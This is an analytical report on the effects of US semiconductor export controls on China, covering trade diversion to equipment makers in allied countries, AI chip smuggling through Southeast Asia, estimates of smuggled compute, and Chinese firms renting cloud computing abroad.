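The study uses monthly exports of 32 products from January 2017 to August 2024. Seventeen are types of equipment, and the rest are chips, related components and wafer materials. The US government tightened its export controls four times in this period. The measures of June 2020 and August 2022 covered only chips, while those of October 2022 and November 2023 also covered five of the 17 types of equipment. The study leaves out measures against named companies such as Huawei, because other Chinese firms could still buy the same products.

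Bonnet and colleagues use the same kind of triple comparison that Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov applied to Russia's neighbours. They compare restricted products with unrestricted ones, China with other destinations, and the months before each measure with the months after. Suppose European exports of a restricted machine to China double. Over the same period, exports of that machine to other countries grow by 20%, exports of unrestricted products to China grow by 25%, and exports of unrestricted products elsewhere don't change. The two background trends together account for growth of 50% (1.20 × 1.25 = 1.50). Exports of the machine to China are therefore 33% higher than those trends predict (2.00 / 1.50 ≈ 1.33), and the method attributes that difference to the controls.

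| Exporter | Equipment sold to China | Chips sold to China |
|---|---|---|
| United States | no significant change | −22% |
| European Union | +139% | no significant change |
| Japan | +65% | −16% |
| Singapore | +94% | +37% |
| South Korea | no significant change | no significant change |
| Malaysia | no significant change | no significant change |
| Taiwan | −38% | −26% |

Equipment exports from the six exporters other than the United States rose by 66% on average, or about $11.5 billion a year. Their chip exports did not change significantly overall. The falls in American and Japanese chip exports are the least certain figures in the table. A second method, which uses only months with some exports, gives an American fall of 36% instead of 21.6%.

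### Why the controls look like a small tax

Bonnet and colleagues also convert these changes into export-tax equivalents, the tax on exports that would have had the same effect:

export-tax equivalent = proportional fall in exports ÷ trade elasticity

They assume an elasticity of 5, so that a 1% rise in cost cuts exports by 5%. The two estimates for American chips then correspond to taxes of 4.3% and 7.2%. Elasticities of 3 and 7 widen the range to between 3% and 12%. For foreign equipment makers, the same calculation gives an implicit subsidy of 4.5% to 13.2%. (Simple division is only accurate for small changes. With a constant elasticity of 5, the chip figures would be about 5% and 9%.)

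The estimated tax is only 4% to 7% because customs codes are broad and include many chips that remained legal. Suppose banned chips make up a fifth of the trade under one code and their sales stop completely. Exports under the code fall by 20%, which the formula converts into a 4% tax, even though no buyer can get a banned chip by paying 4% more. The figure is an average across banned and legal chips, so it can't be compared with the 25% premium in Russia, which came from the prices of Western goods that Russians bought.

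### Stockpiling and new factories

Chinese firms had another reason to buy foreign machines in 2023, because Japan and the Netherlands were preparing their own controls under American pressure. Japan announced its rules on 31 March and enforced them from 23 July, and the Dutch rules took effect on 1 September. The monthly estimates are consistent with a rush to buy before the controls took effect. Third-country equipment exports showed no significant rise in the first seven months after an American measure, but were 95% higher in the eighth, which for the October 2022 measure was June 2023.

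Hayakawa (2024), in *The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations*, found a surge in Dutch and Japanese equipment exports to China from April 2023 and attributed it to last-minute demand. After accounting for the surge, he found that the October 2022 measures reduced Dutch exports and left Japanese exports unchanged. Higher average prices accounted for most of the surge, so Chinese buyers were choosing more expensive machines or paying more for the same ones.

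Stockpiling before the allied rules took effect seems to explain only part of the increase in sales, because sales did not drop afterwards. Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi, in *The Trade Effects of Export Control Regulations in Japan*, found that Japan's equipment exports to China rose after the controls were announced and again after they were enforced, in data that run to December 2023. Japan had restricted only 22 kinds of manufacturing equipment and one kind of inspection equipment, and officials could still grant licences for those. Bonnet and colleagues estimate a 28% increase after the American measures of October 2022 and a 74% increase after those of November 2023, when both allied controls were already in force. However, Chinese buyers may still have been stockpiling because they feared another round of restrictions.

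China's industrial policy is harder to rule out as an explanation. A state investment fund put about $20 billion into the chip industry in its first phase and a further $28 billion in a second phase that began in 2019. The new factories needed machines several years later, regardless of US restrictions. The comparison with unrestricted products removes this effect only if Chinese demand for those products grew just as fast.

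When Bonnet and colleagues adjusted for China's monthly demand for each broader family of products, the estimated increase shrank from 66% to about 37%, though it remained statistically significant. Nearly half of the headline effect may therefore reflect China's growing demand for that kind of machinery. They could not adjust for monthly demand for each individual product, because the export controls apply to particular products sold to China from particular months, and the adjustment would have removed the controls' effect as well. The 37% is a better starting point than the 66%, but it could still be too high if the new factories particularly wanted the restricted machines.

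The method also assumes that restricted and unrestricted exports moved in parallel before the controls. Bonnet and colleagues report no significant difference in that period, but their estimates show one eight months before the controls. They tested nine pre-control months, so one such result could easily be due to chance.

### American sales that held steady

In Viner's example, the second-best supplier gains the sales that the best one loses, but American equipment makers do not seem to have lost many sales. The central estimate is a 19% rise in their exports to China, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from a fall of about 5% to a rise of about 49%. China's total equipment imports grew so much that European, Japanese and Singaporean firms could sell more without taking orders from American ones. These figures cannot provide a meaningful leakage rate, because the dollar value of the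 supply withheld is close to zero.

Hayakawa reached a very different result, estimating that the October 2022 measures cut the value of American equipment exports to China by 63%. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the studies' different comparisons. Hayakawa controls for China's total demand for equipment, so he in effect compares American sales there with other countries' sales there. If rivals sell 66% more and American firms sell the same amount, American sales fall by 40% relative to theirs. Bonnet and colleagues compare American exports to China with American exports elsewhere, and find no change by that measure. The gap between 40% and 63% suggests that American sales did fall for a while. Hayakawa's data stop in September 2023, and Bonnet and colleagues also describe a mild dip after October 2022, followed by a modest recovery.

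American firms also changed what they sold. In December 2020, the United States restricted sales to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, with the strictest limits on equipment for the most advanced chips. Hayakawa found that the average price of American equipment exported to China then fell by 44% while the quantity rose by 88%. He suggests that Chinese firms were buying cheaper machines for older types of chips, partly to prepare for further restrictions. Export revenue can therefore stay steady even when buyers are getting less capable equipment.

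Europe's increase is the largest, but it is weaker evidence of diversion than Japan's. The leading European supplier is the Dutch company ASML, whose lithography machines help make roughly 90% of the world's semiconductors, according to EUISS's *Tech War 2.0* (2025). No American company makes comparable machines, and a chipmaker cannot use a lithography machine in place of an American etching machine. Chinese customers who could not get ASML's most advanced models reportedly bought more of the older ones still available, switching to a worse product from the same supplier. Japanese firms do compete with American ones in etching and deposition, so their extra sales are more likely to have replaced American equipment.

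### How American law reaches foreign-made goods

Taiwan is the exception in the table, partly because of American law. Under the foreign direct product rule, American export controls can apply to a product made abroad if its manufacturer used certain American technology or software. A Taiwanese chipmaker may therefore need an American licence to sell a chip to a Chinese customer, even if the chip contains no American parts and never enters the United States. A separate rule covers foreign goods whose controlled American content exceeds 25% of their value.

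The United States first used the direct product rule on a large scale against Huawei. It restricted American sales to the company in May 2019, but foreign factories could still supply Huawei with advanced chips. In May 2020 it extended the rule to foreign-made chips that Huawei had designed, and in August to chips that Huawei bought but had not designed. Hayakawa and Ito, in *The ripple beyond borders*, report that the main Korean and Taiwanese manufacturers stopped supplying Huawei with cutting-edge chips from September. In October 2022, the United States widened the rule again to cover advanced computing chips for China more generally.

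In the three-country model, the rule lets B's government extend its ban to C's factories without asking C's government to pass a law. It works best on firms with a lot to lose. Taiwan's largest chipmaker, TSMC, makes chips for Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm, and could lose much more by defying Washington than by giving up some Chinese orders. Taiwan is also politically close to the United States. Bonnet and colleagues can't separate the effect of the law from the effects of commercial ties and political alignment.

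The size of Taiwan's response is also uncertain. Hayakawa found no significant fall in exports of the island's main category of chips to China, although Korean exports of memory chips fell by 39% after the 2020 extension and by a further 31% after the 2022 one. Taiwan's exports of graphics processors to China rose after August 2022 because Nvidia designed slower versions that it could legally sell there.

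The rule applies unevenly to equipment as well. Hayakawa suggests that Dutch machines depend more on American technology than Japanese ones do, which would explain why he finds that only Dutch exports fell. The controls mostly did not cover older machines, whoever made them.

### Lost customers and new suppliers

Trade statistics cannot show which firms changed partners. In *Securing Technological Leadership*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) used a database of supplier relationships to follow both the Chinese firms on US restricted lists and their American suppliers. These lists restrict sales to particular firms in many industries.

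The American suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including some that were not on any list, perhaps because those customers might have passed the goods on. Over the next three years, the suppliers did not find new customers at home or in allied countries to make up for the loss. Their revenues fell by about 8.6% relative to similar firms. In the 20 trading days after an announcement, their share prices fell by an average of 2.5% more than market movements would predict. Crosignani and colleagues convert this into a total loss of $130 billion in market value, which reflects investors' estimate of future losses rather than annual lost sales.

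The restricted Chinese firms lost American suppliers, found new Chinese ones and ended up with about the same number in total. Allied-country suppliers that already sold to these firms earned roughly 14% to 17% more revenue, with no significant gain in profitability. This is trade diversion as Viner described it, and it benefited both Chinese and allied-country rivals of the American suppliers. But the number of suppliers doesn't show whether the replacements' products were as good.

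Some foreign suppliers lost sales instead. Hayakawa and Ito studied 17 Japanese firms that supplied Huawei with parts other than cutting-edge chips. The firms' exports to China fell in 2020, probably because Huawei could not build as many phones without the chips. The suppliers that did the most research were still selling less to unrelated Chinese firms in 2021, perhaps because they had customised their parts for Huawei. Cutting off one component can reduce demand for the parts used with it, an effect that a model of interchangeable goods leaves out.

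Ando, Hayakawa and Kimura (2024), in *Supply Chain Decoupling*, found no clear break in trade between whole industries, although some American controls affected Japanese exports of narrowly defined products. Hayakawa reports that Ando and colleagues found that after the restrictions on SMIC, Japan sold China fewer advanced products for smartphones but more inputs for chipmaking. Jinji, Ito and Matsuura (2025), in *The impact of US export controls on firms’ export behavior*, report that Japanese firms sold less to Chinese companies on the American list and more to Chinese companies outside it. Restricting named buyers can therefore divert sales to other buyers in the same country.

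### Allied controls after August 2024

The Dutch government extended its own export licensing to more of ASML's machines in September 2024, just after the Joint Research Centre's data end. According to the Japanese company Timewell, the United States tightened the foreign direct product rule for equipment used to make advanced chips that December and added 140 companies to its restricted list.

These measures have narrowed the range of machines China can buy, but the country still accounted for 33% of ASML's sales in 2025, according to Bruegel's *Revamping Europe's chips strategy*. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress in 2026, would stop ASML from selling any lithography systems to China.

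The evidence on diversion supports such a law. CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead* argues that controls must block foreign as well as American sources, or foreign competitors will take the market and help China catch up. But a wider ban would cost the allies more and give China more reason to retaliate. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* points to China's existing export restrictions on critical minerals and to April 2026 regulations that brought together its scattered legal tools for retaliation. It also warns that disruption to memory chips made in China could hurt American cloud companies and slow European efforts to expand AI.

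## AI chips re-exported to China through Southeast Asia

Chinese chipmakers that could not buy American machines could order Japanese ones, but AI developers in China had no comparable foreign alternative to Nvidia. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that developers had used Chinese chips for only two of the 22 notable models built entirely in China by 2025 whose hardware is publicly known. Most of the other 20 presumably used American chips, some of them bought legally before the rules tightened. Developers who wanted more American chips had to find another route, and investigators have focused most on routes through Southeast Asia.

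CNAS distinguishes two routes. In one, shell companies in third countries buy small batches of chips from resellers and send them on to China. In the other, a cloud company buys large batches from Nvidia or a server maker, ostensibly for its own data centres, and re-exports some of them. Having a real data-centre business helps the company answer a seller's questions about a large order. Both routes are deflection, since the Chinese buyer ends up with the American chip.

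### The Supermicro indictment

The largest case so far involves Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. The US Justice Department has indicted several of its employees and arrested an executive. Prosecutors allege that the employees sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, which passed them on to China through brokers. The front company supposedly ordered far more servers than it could store or use. The case features prominently in *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by the AI research group Epoch AI.

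The indictment alleges that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025, and that most of the other servers went there too, but it gives no amount for those. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers reached China. The allegations were still unproven when Epoch AI published in April 2026. If they are true, Supermicro and Nvidia sold at normal prices and the middlemen kept the markup, like the traders in C who resold B's chip.

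### What investigators know about Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. When Nvidia inventoried the company's sites, it found servers equivalent to only about 86,000 chips. Bloomberg reported both chip counts, and Epoch AI counts the difference of about 50,000 as possible smuggling. The gap could also have an innocent explanation, such as chips in storage or in transit between sites.

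The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to the official chronology in The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). In May 2025, the department asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list, and American agents inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its then head, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took charge of a criminal investigation.

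*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed kept importing Nvidia hardware after Nvidia says it cut the company off. Other sellers may have supplied Megaspeed, as neutral traders did in Russia when Western brands withdrew.

On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other businesses in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its entity list, so they need a licence to buy advanced chips. The filing, quoted in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), cites a "significant risk" that the businesses are or will be involved in diversion. The listing therefore doesn't establish that any chip reached China.

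The most detailed evidence about Megaspeed's business comes from internal records that Reuters reviewed. The story is carried in AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). The records cover 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth US$13.3 billion (the AsiaOne headline uses Singapore dollars). The total combines hardware orders with deposits and loans, so it is not the value of chips bought. It also includes about $300 million of agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026).

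Some of the largest entries involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which is also on the November list. They include a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and an order of $1.52 billion for 440. Both come to about $3.45 million per system, so the deposit may have covered the full price of the hardware. On paper, however, Apex was buying the use of chips in overseas data centres, which Chinese companies could often do legally at the time. The records do not identify the final users or show any hardware reaching China.

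Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American export controls. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex "erroneous" and denies diverting restricted chips (Liang, 2026, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told House lawmakers at the start of December that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed did not divert chips to China (ABC News, 2026, *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe*). Two days later, he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) summarises Huang's defence as a claim that Nvidia did not know.

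By early December 2026, prosecutors had subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness in both the Supermicro and Megaspeed investigations, according to AsiaOne's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026). Supermicro says Megaspeed was never its customer, and Epoch AI also thinks Megaspeed and the front company in the indictment are different businesses. Adding the two cases together therefore probably doesn't count the same chips twice.

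### Malaysia's imports and permits

Malaysia has many of the region's new data centres, including some of Megaspeed's. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computers to Malaysia in March 2025, compared with $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. In April 2025, Malaysia imported $2.74 billion of graphics processing units, the type of chip Nvidia makes. TrendForce (2025) reported that their final destination was unclear.

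Data centres could have used most of the chips. $2.74 billion buys roughly 80,000 chips at about $34,000 each, the average price implied by Epoch AI's figures for Megaspeed's missing chips. They would need about 160 megawatts of electricity if each used 2 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling. Malaysia had about 1,300 megawatts of data-centre capacity in mid-2025 and another 3,000 under development, according to The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem* (2025). Buyers were also rushing to get chips before an American rule capping exports to most countries took effect in May 2025, though the rule was later withdrawn.

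Epoch AI has also pointed to a gap in Malaysia's trade records, which show $3.8 billion of imports and $0.6 billion of exports. Like the gaps in Armenia's records, this is a reason to investigate, but it does not measure smuggling, because servers that stay in a Malaysian data centre never appear as exports.

Malaysia had little legal power over chips leaving the country in early 2025, because its Strategic Trade Act did not list Nvidia-powered servers as controlled goods. Malaysia's trade minister said in an interview reported by Fortune (2025) that the United States had asked the country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and he set up a task force to tighten the rules. In July 2025, the trade ministry began requiring a permit and 30 days' notice to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country.

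A permit rule is a partial version of the shared ban in the three-country model, because C's government now has its own reason to stop a shipment. But the rule relies on exporters declaring what they are sending, so it must be backed by inspections. Malaysian officials seized shipments in 2026, and in November the United States began requiring new licences for chips going to five countries. Seizure counts are as ambiguous as the American customs discrepancies, since they rise with inspections as well as with smuggling.

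### Estimating the total from both ends

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought AI chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. This excludes chips that Chinese firms use in data centres abroad. Smuggled chips must be diverted from the legal supply chain and then sold in China, so Epoch AI made one calculation based on diversions and another based on sales.

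The first calculation uses 12 alleged cases that Epoch AI compiled from indictments and news reports. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The Supermicro case accounts for 141,000 H100e and the Megaspeed case for 111,000, so nearly 90% of the total depends on two unproven cases.

Epoch AI then lowers the figures because allegations may be false and chips may not have reached China. In the Megaspeed case, it allows for the possibility that none did. Next, it raises the total because journalists and investigators miss some smuggling. Its central assumption is that they have detected about a quarter of it, based partly on detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. Detection rates for drugs would be less suitable because catching one chip smuggler can reveal years of earlier sales.

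For a rough estimate, suppose three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the others reached China, for a total of about 190,000 H100e. Taking off a further 20%, Epoch AI's general allowance for inaccurate reporting, leaves about 152,000. If that is a quarter of all smuggling, the total is about 610,000. Epoch AI's own median estimate of 530,000 comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain number at random thousands of times and records the spread of results.

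Changing the detection rate to 80% in the rough version reduces the total to 190,000, and changing it to 10% raises the total to about 1.5 million. Epoch AI's interval for this calculation is nearly the same, at 180,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate therefore matters more than anything in the case files, and it is an analogy with other crimes. (Epoch AI gives its likely range as 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a note.)

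The second calculation estimates the size of the market inside China, where selling controlled chips is legal and sellers advertise. Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops a month later. Some sold dozens of chips a month, but one vendor described a single order of 2,000.

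For 2024, the estimate assumes between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. The logarithmic midpoints of these ranges are 75 vendors and about 1,560 chips each, which gives 118,000 chips. If 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, the total is about 144,000. The full model allows for a few very large sellers and for higher sales while the United States was blocking Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025. Its median for the whole period is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

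Epoch AI combined the two calculations by averaging their simulated results, with more weight on the first. The combined median, 660,000, is closer to the higher of the two because both distributions have a long tail of very large totals, and averaging pulls the median towards them. Averaging also narrows the interval. This would be fully justified if the errors in the two calculations were unrelated, but five of the 12 cases also appear in the resale evidence, and some of the servers on sale in China in 2025 may have been those in the Supermicro indictment. The true uncertainty is therefore probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

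### How the other estimates compare

CNAS estimated in June 2025 that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It modelled the two routes, shell companies and cloud companies, to reach this figure. As a rough check, it also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese websites, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS describes the listings data as patchy and probably unreliable.

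The newsletter ChinaTalk later extended the CNAS figure into 2025. Epoch AI compares the three estimates:

| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | H100e, 2024 | H100e, 2024 and 2025 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 | none |
| ChinaTalk | uses CNAS | uses CNAS | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 663,000 |

The estimates differ more in H100 equivalents than in number of chips because they assume different mixes of chip models. Epoch AI assumes more H100s and fewer A100s in 2024 than CNAS does, and more B200s in 2025 than ChinaTalk does. It counts an older A100 as about 0.3 of an H100 and a newer B200 as about 2.5, so a smuggler who moves the same number of chips each year can deliver far more computing power as the chips improve.

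The agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS, ChinaTalk started from the CNAS number, and all three rely on the same few newspaper investigations. If those reporters overestimated the market, all three estimates are probably too high.

CNAS estimated that smuggled chips provided about 10% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they provided about a third of China's total AI compute by the end of 2025. Part of the increase comes from differences in method, but CNAS had expected the share to grow because the United States blocked H20 sales in April 2025.

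### The resale premium as a tariff

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips resell in China for roughly 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. By the formula from the three-country example, the ban is therefore equivalent to a tariff of roughly 50% to 100% for buyers of smuggled chips.

The premium varies by deal. In the two cases where Epoch AI gives both prices, one batch went from $180 million to $230 million, a premium of 28%, and another from about $50 million to $103 million, a premium of 106%. Even the lower premium is slightly above the one of about 25% on Western brands in Russia, as expected for a more tightly controlled product. The full cost to the buyer is probably higher still, because smuggled servers usually come without the manufacturer's support.

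However, CNAS cites a September 2024 Financial Times article reporting that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. If chips cost twice as much in China, renting them should cost more there too. Older chips bought before the controls, lower running costs or data centres with too few customers could explain the difference, but the report is still a reason to doubt that every buyer in China paid the premium.

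In the two biggest smuggling cases, the servers cost roughly $17,000 per H100e at the manufacturer's price. At that price, all 660,000 smuggled H100e would have cost about $11 billion, and a premium of 50% to 100% would have added between $5.5 billion and $11 billion. Some of the premium covered bribes, fees and lost shipments, and the rest was profit for middlemen. CNAS estimates profits of $140 million from just three reported cases. The Bureau of Industry and Security was then spending about $55 million a year on enforcing all its export controls.

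Smugglers with large profits can absorb higher costs without raising prices. If they charge 200 for a chip that costs them 130 to deliver, enforcement that raises that cost to 150 mostly reduces their profit. The price rises only if some of them quit or bring in fewer chips. Catching one large supplier can therefore have more effect than slightly raising costs for all of them.

### How much of the shortfall smuggling refilled

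Calculating the leakage rate requires an estimate of how many chips the controls kept out of China. Epoch AI puts 660,000 H100e at roughly 3% of the world's AI compute, which implies a world stock of about 22 million H100e. It also puts the alleged cases, nearly 300,000 H100e, at about a quarter of what China obtained from legal imports and domestic production, which implies about 1.2 million H100e from those sources.

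Suppose China would have held 20% of the world stock, or 4.4 million H100e, without the controls. It obtained 1.2 million without smuggling, which left a shortfall of 3.2 million. Smuggling made up 660,000 of that, or 21%. If China would instead have held 10%, or 2.2 million, the shortfall was 1 million, and smuggling made up 66% of it.

| China's share of the world stock without controls | Shortfall (H100e) | Share refilled at the median | Share refilled across Epoch AI's interval |
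|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 million | 66% | 29% to 160% |
| 15% | 2.1 million | 31% | 14% to 76% |
| 20% | 3.2 million | 21% | 9% to 50% |
| 30% | 5.4 million | 12% | 5% to 30% |

A rate of 160% would mean that smuggling gave China more compute than it would have had with no controls. That is hard to believe, so if smuggling was near the top of the interval, China's share without controls must have been well above 10%.

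Nobody can observe what share of AI chips China would buy without restrictions, but the leakage estimate depends heavily on it. Nvidia told investors in late 2023 that China and other newly restricted destinations had been providing 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. American companies have since greatly increased their spending on AI, which would have reduced China's share even if its purchases had kept growing. China produces around 17% of the world's economic output, so a share of 15% to 20% seems more plausible than 10%, which would put the median leakage rate at perhaps 20% to 30%.

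The calculation also treats the world stock as fixed, so that every chip China did not get went to another buyer. This is reasonable when factories are running at full capacity, but if Nvidia could have made extra chips for China, the shortfall was larger and the leakage rate lower. Rounding adds uncertainty too, because a figure that rounds to 3% can be anything from 2.5% to 3.5%, which puts the world stock between 19 million and 26 million chips. The leakage rate then ranges from 16% to 26% for a Chinese share of 20%, and from 46% to 96% for a share of 10%.

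These rates exclude rented computing and substitute chips. Suppose, for illustration, that 400,000 of the 1.2 million H100e were Chinese chips that firms bought only because of the controls. With a share of 20%, the controls would then have withheld 3.6 million H100e, and China would have recovered 1.06 million through smuggling and substitutes combined. The rate would rise from 21% to 29%.

### Whether smuggling defeats the controls

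Some critics conclude that a government cannot enforce controls on a product this valuable and portable. Smugglers in a few cases earned more than the responsible agency spends on enforcement in a year. Megaspeed kept importing Nvidia chips after Nvidia stopped selling to it, and it was blacklisted more than two years after the Commerce Department began its inquiry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports about the company, according to The Express Tribune. If enforcement cannot improve, the controls mainly enrich dishonest sellers and burden those who follow the rules.

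CNAS agrees that smuggling on this scale "significantly undermines" the controls, but it argues for better enforcement. The bureau's enforcement budget had fallen in real terms even as its responsibilities grew. CNAS wants sellers to notify the bureau whenever a controlled chip is exported or changes hands, and chips to carry software that lets owners prove the chips are not in China. It also proposes rewarding whistleblowers and raising the bureau's total budget from $191 million to $313 million. Governments had tried few of these measures, so the record up to 2025 is weak evidence that controls cannot work. In Congress, both parties favour tighter enforcement. Tim Scott, the Senate committee's Republican chairman, said in December that the door to China "must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

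Export controls can limit China's computing power even when some chips are smuggled past them. Buyers who pay an extra 50% to 100% get fewer chips for their money, and all the chips smuggled by the end of 2025 provided about as much compute as one American developer, xAI, had at the time. Epoch AI's median estimate of China's total, including smuggled chips, was about 1.9 million H100e, or 8% to 9% of the world stock. Smuggled chips are also spread among many buyers, whereas training the largest models takes tens of thousands of similar chips in one place. Newspaper reports of orders for 200 or 300 chips at a time suggest that gathering so many was difficult, though the Supermicro allegations, if true, show that far larger deliveries were possible.

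This defence of the controls is weaker towards the top of Epoch AI's interval. If smugglers brought in 1.6 million H100e, they supplied more than all legal and domestic sources combined, and China held nearly 13% of the world stock. Epoch AI also estimates that smuggling tripled from 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, although it thinks the recent disruption of several large operations may have slowed the flow.

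Much of the disagreement is about what the controls are for. If they are meant to keep chips from a military laboratory that needs only a few hundred, they have failed, because it can almost certainly get them, and moderately better enforcement would not change that. Limiting the total computing available to Chinese developers is a more achievable aim, and on the most plausible assumptions smuggling has made up only a minority of the shortfall. The resale premium also suggests that enforcement can still raise costs. Buyers pay 1.5 to 2 times the normal price for a smuggled Nvidia chip, presumably because they expect that getting the same work out of Chinese chips would cost at least as much. The price may therefore be able to rise further before they switch.

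## Rented computing abroad and the US rule of November 2026

The American controls of October 2022 applied to shipments of chips, not to their use. A Chinese developer could rent Nvidia's best chips in a Malaysian data centre, upload its training data and download the finished model. The chips stayed in Malaysia, so the developer imported a service rather than hardware. American law generally allowed this for four years.

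### Why renting was legal

The exception dates from January 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an opinion that selling computing capacity over a network is not subject to the export regulations. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Exporting meant shipping hardware or handing over software or technology, whereas a customer in Shanghai who ran a job on someone else's machine received only the results.

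BIS closed a related gap in November 2023. Since then, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary therefore could not buy H100s for a data centre in Singapore unless the seller had a licence. It could still rent them from a local company, because the licence requirement depended on who received the chips, not who used them.

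Chinese customers presumably paid about the same rent as anyone else, so for work that a firm could do abroad, the tariff equivalent of the chip ban was close to zero at the time. Yet in the same years other buyers paid 1.5 to 2 times the normal price for smuggled chips, so renting can't have suited everyone. Chinese law restricts sending personal data abroad, and a military laboratory would not want a foreign provider to know what it was working on. Renters also risk losing access if the provider ends the lease, a risk that owners of smuggled chips don't face. If renting and smuggling serve partly different customers, closing one route will not move all of its customers to the other.

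### What Chinese firms rent

On an earnings call in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the new American rule left everyone in China with less advanced compute, "no matter when you actually started leasing or building capacities outside of China". According to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026), Lau expected delays in training Tencent's next models. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect its data-centre plans abroad. TechSpot had earlier reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, were training models offshore, typically on Nvidia A100- and H100-family chips. Most of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia. The Megaspeed records show how large a single order could be.

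Purchasing records show the same thing on a very small scale. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* reports that Shenzhen University spent about $28,000, through a Chinese intermediary, on Amazon cloud servers with A100 and H100 chips. That is enough for a few research projects but not enough to train a frontier model.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that researchers know fairly well how much hardware China makes and buys, but not how much it rents in total. Shipping chips to Malaysia creates customs records, but logging in to them from Beijing doesn't, and cloud companies seldom publish their customer lists.

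The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that rented chips abroad could supply about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report probably drawing on the same study, puts this rented compute at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If 2.8 million is about a third of the total, China would have the equivalent of about 8.4 million H100s in all. These forecasts predate the new rule, so they describe what the United States was trying to prevent.

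Two estimates of China's computing capacity allow a rough check for the recent past. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented capacity, and got about 2.7 million H100e, mostly from domestic production and renting. Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025, which leaves out chips abroad, was about 1.9 million. The difference of about 800,000 is close to the think tank's figure for 2026, though the estimates use different methods and may not refer to the same date.

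ChinaTalk also estimated the total from the demand side, based on how much compute China's AI industry needs. *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* arrived at 2.8 million H100e, but its author admits to more "vibes-based guessing" than in the supply-side count. The match between the two estimates therefore supports the total only weakly, and it can't show how much of the total is rented.

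If 800,000 is roughly right, renting has recovered more compute than smuggling. If China would have held 20% of the world's AI compute without the controls, its shortfall was 3.2 million H100e, and smuggling recovered 21% of it. Adding the rented chips raises the leakage rate to 46%. That rate is too high to the extent that Chinese firms would have rented abroad anyway. ByteDance, for example, has good reason to keep some of its computing near TikTok's users, who are outside China.

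### The AI Diffusion Rule

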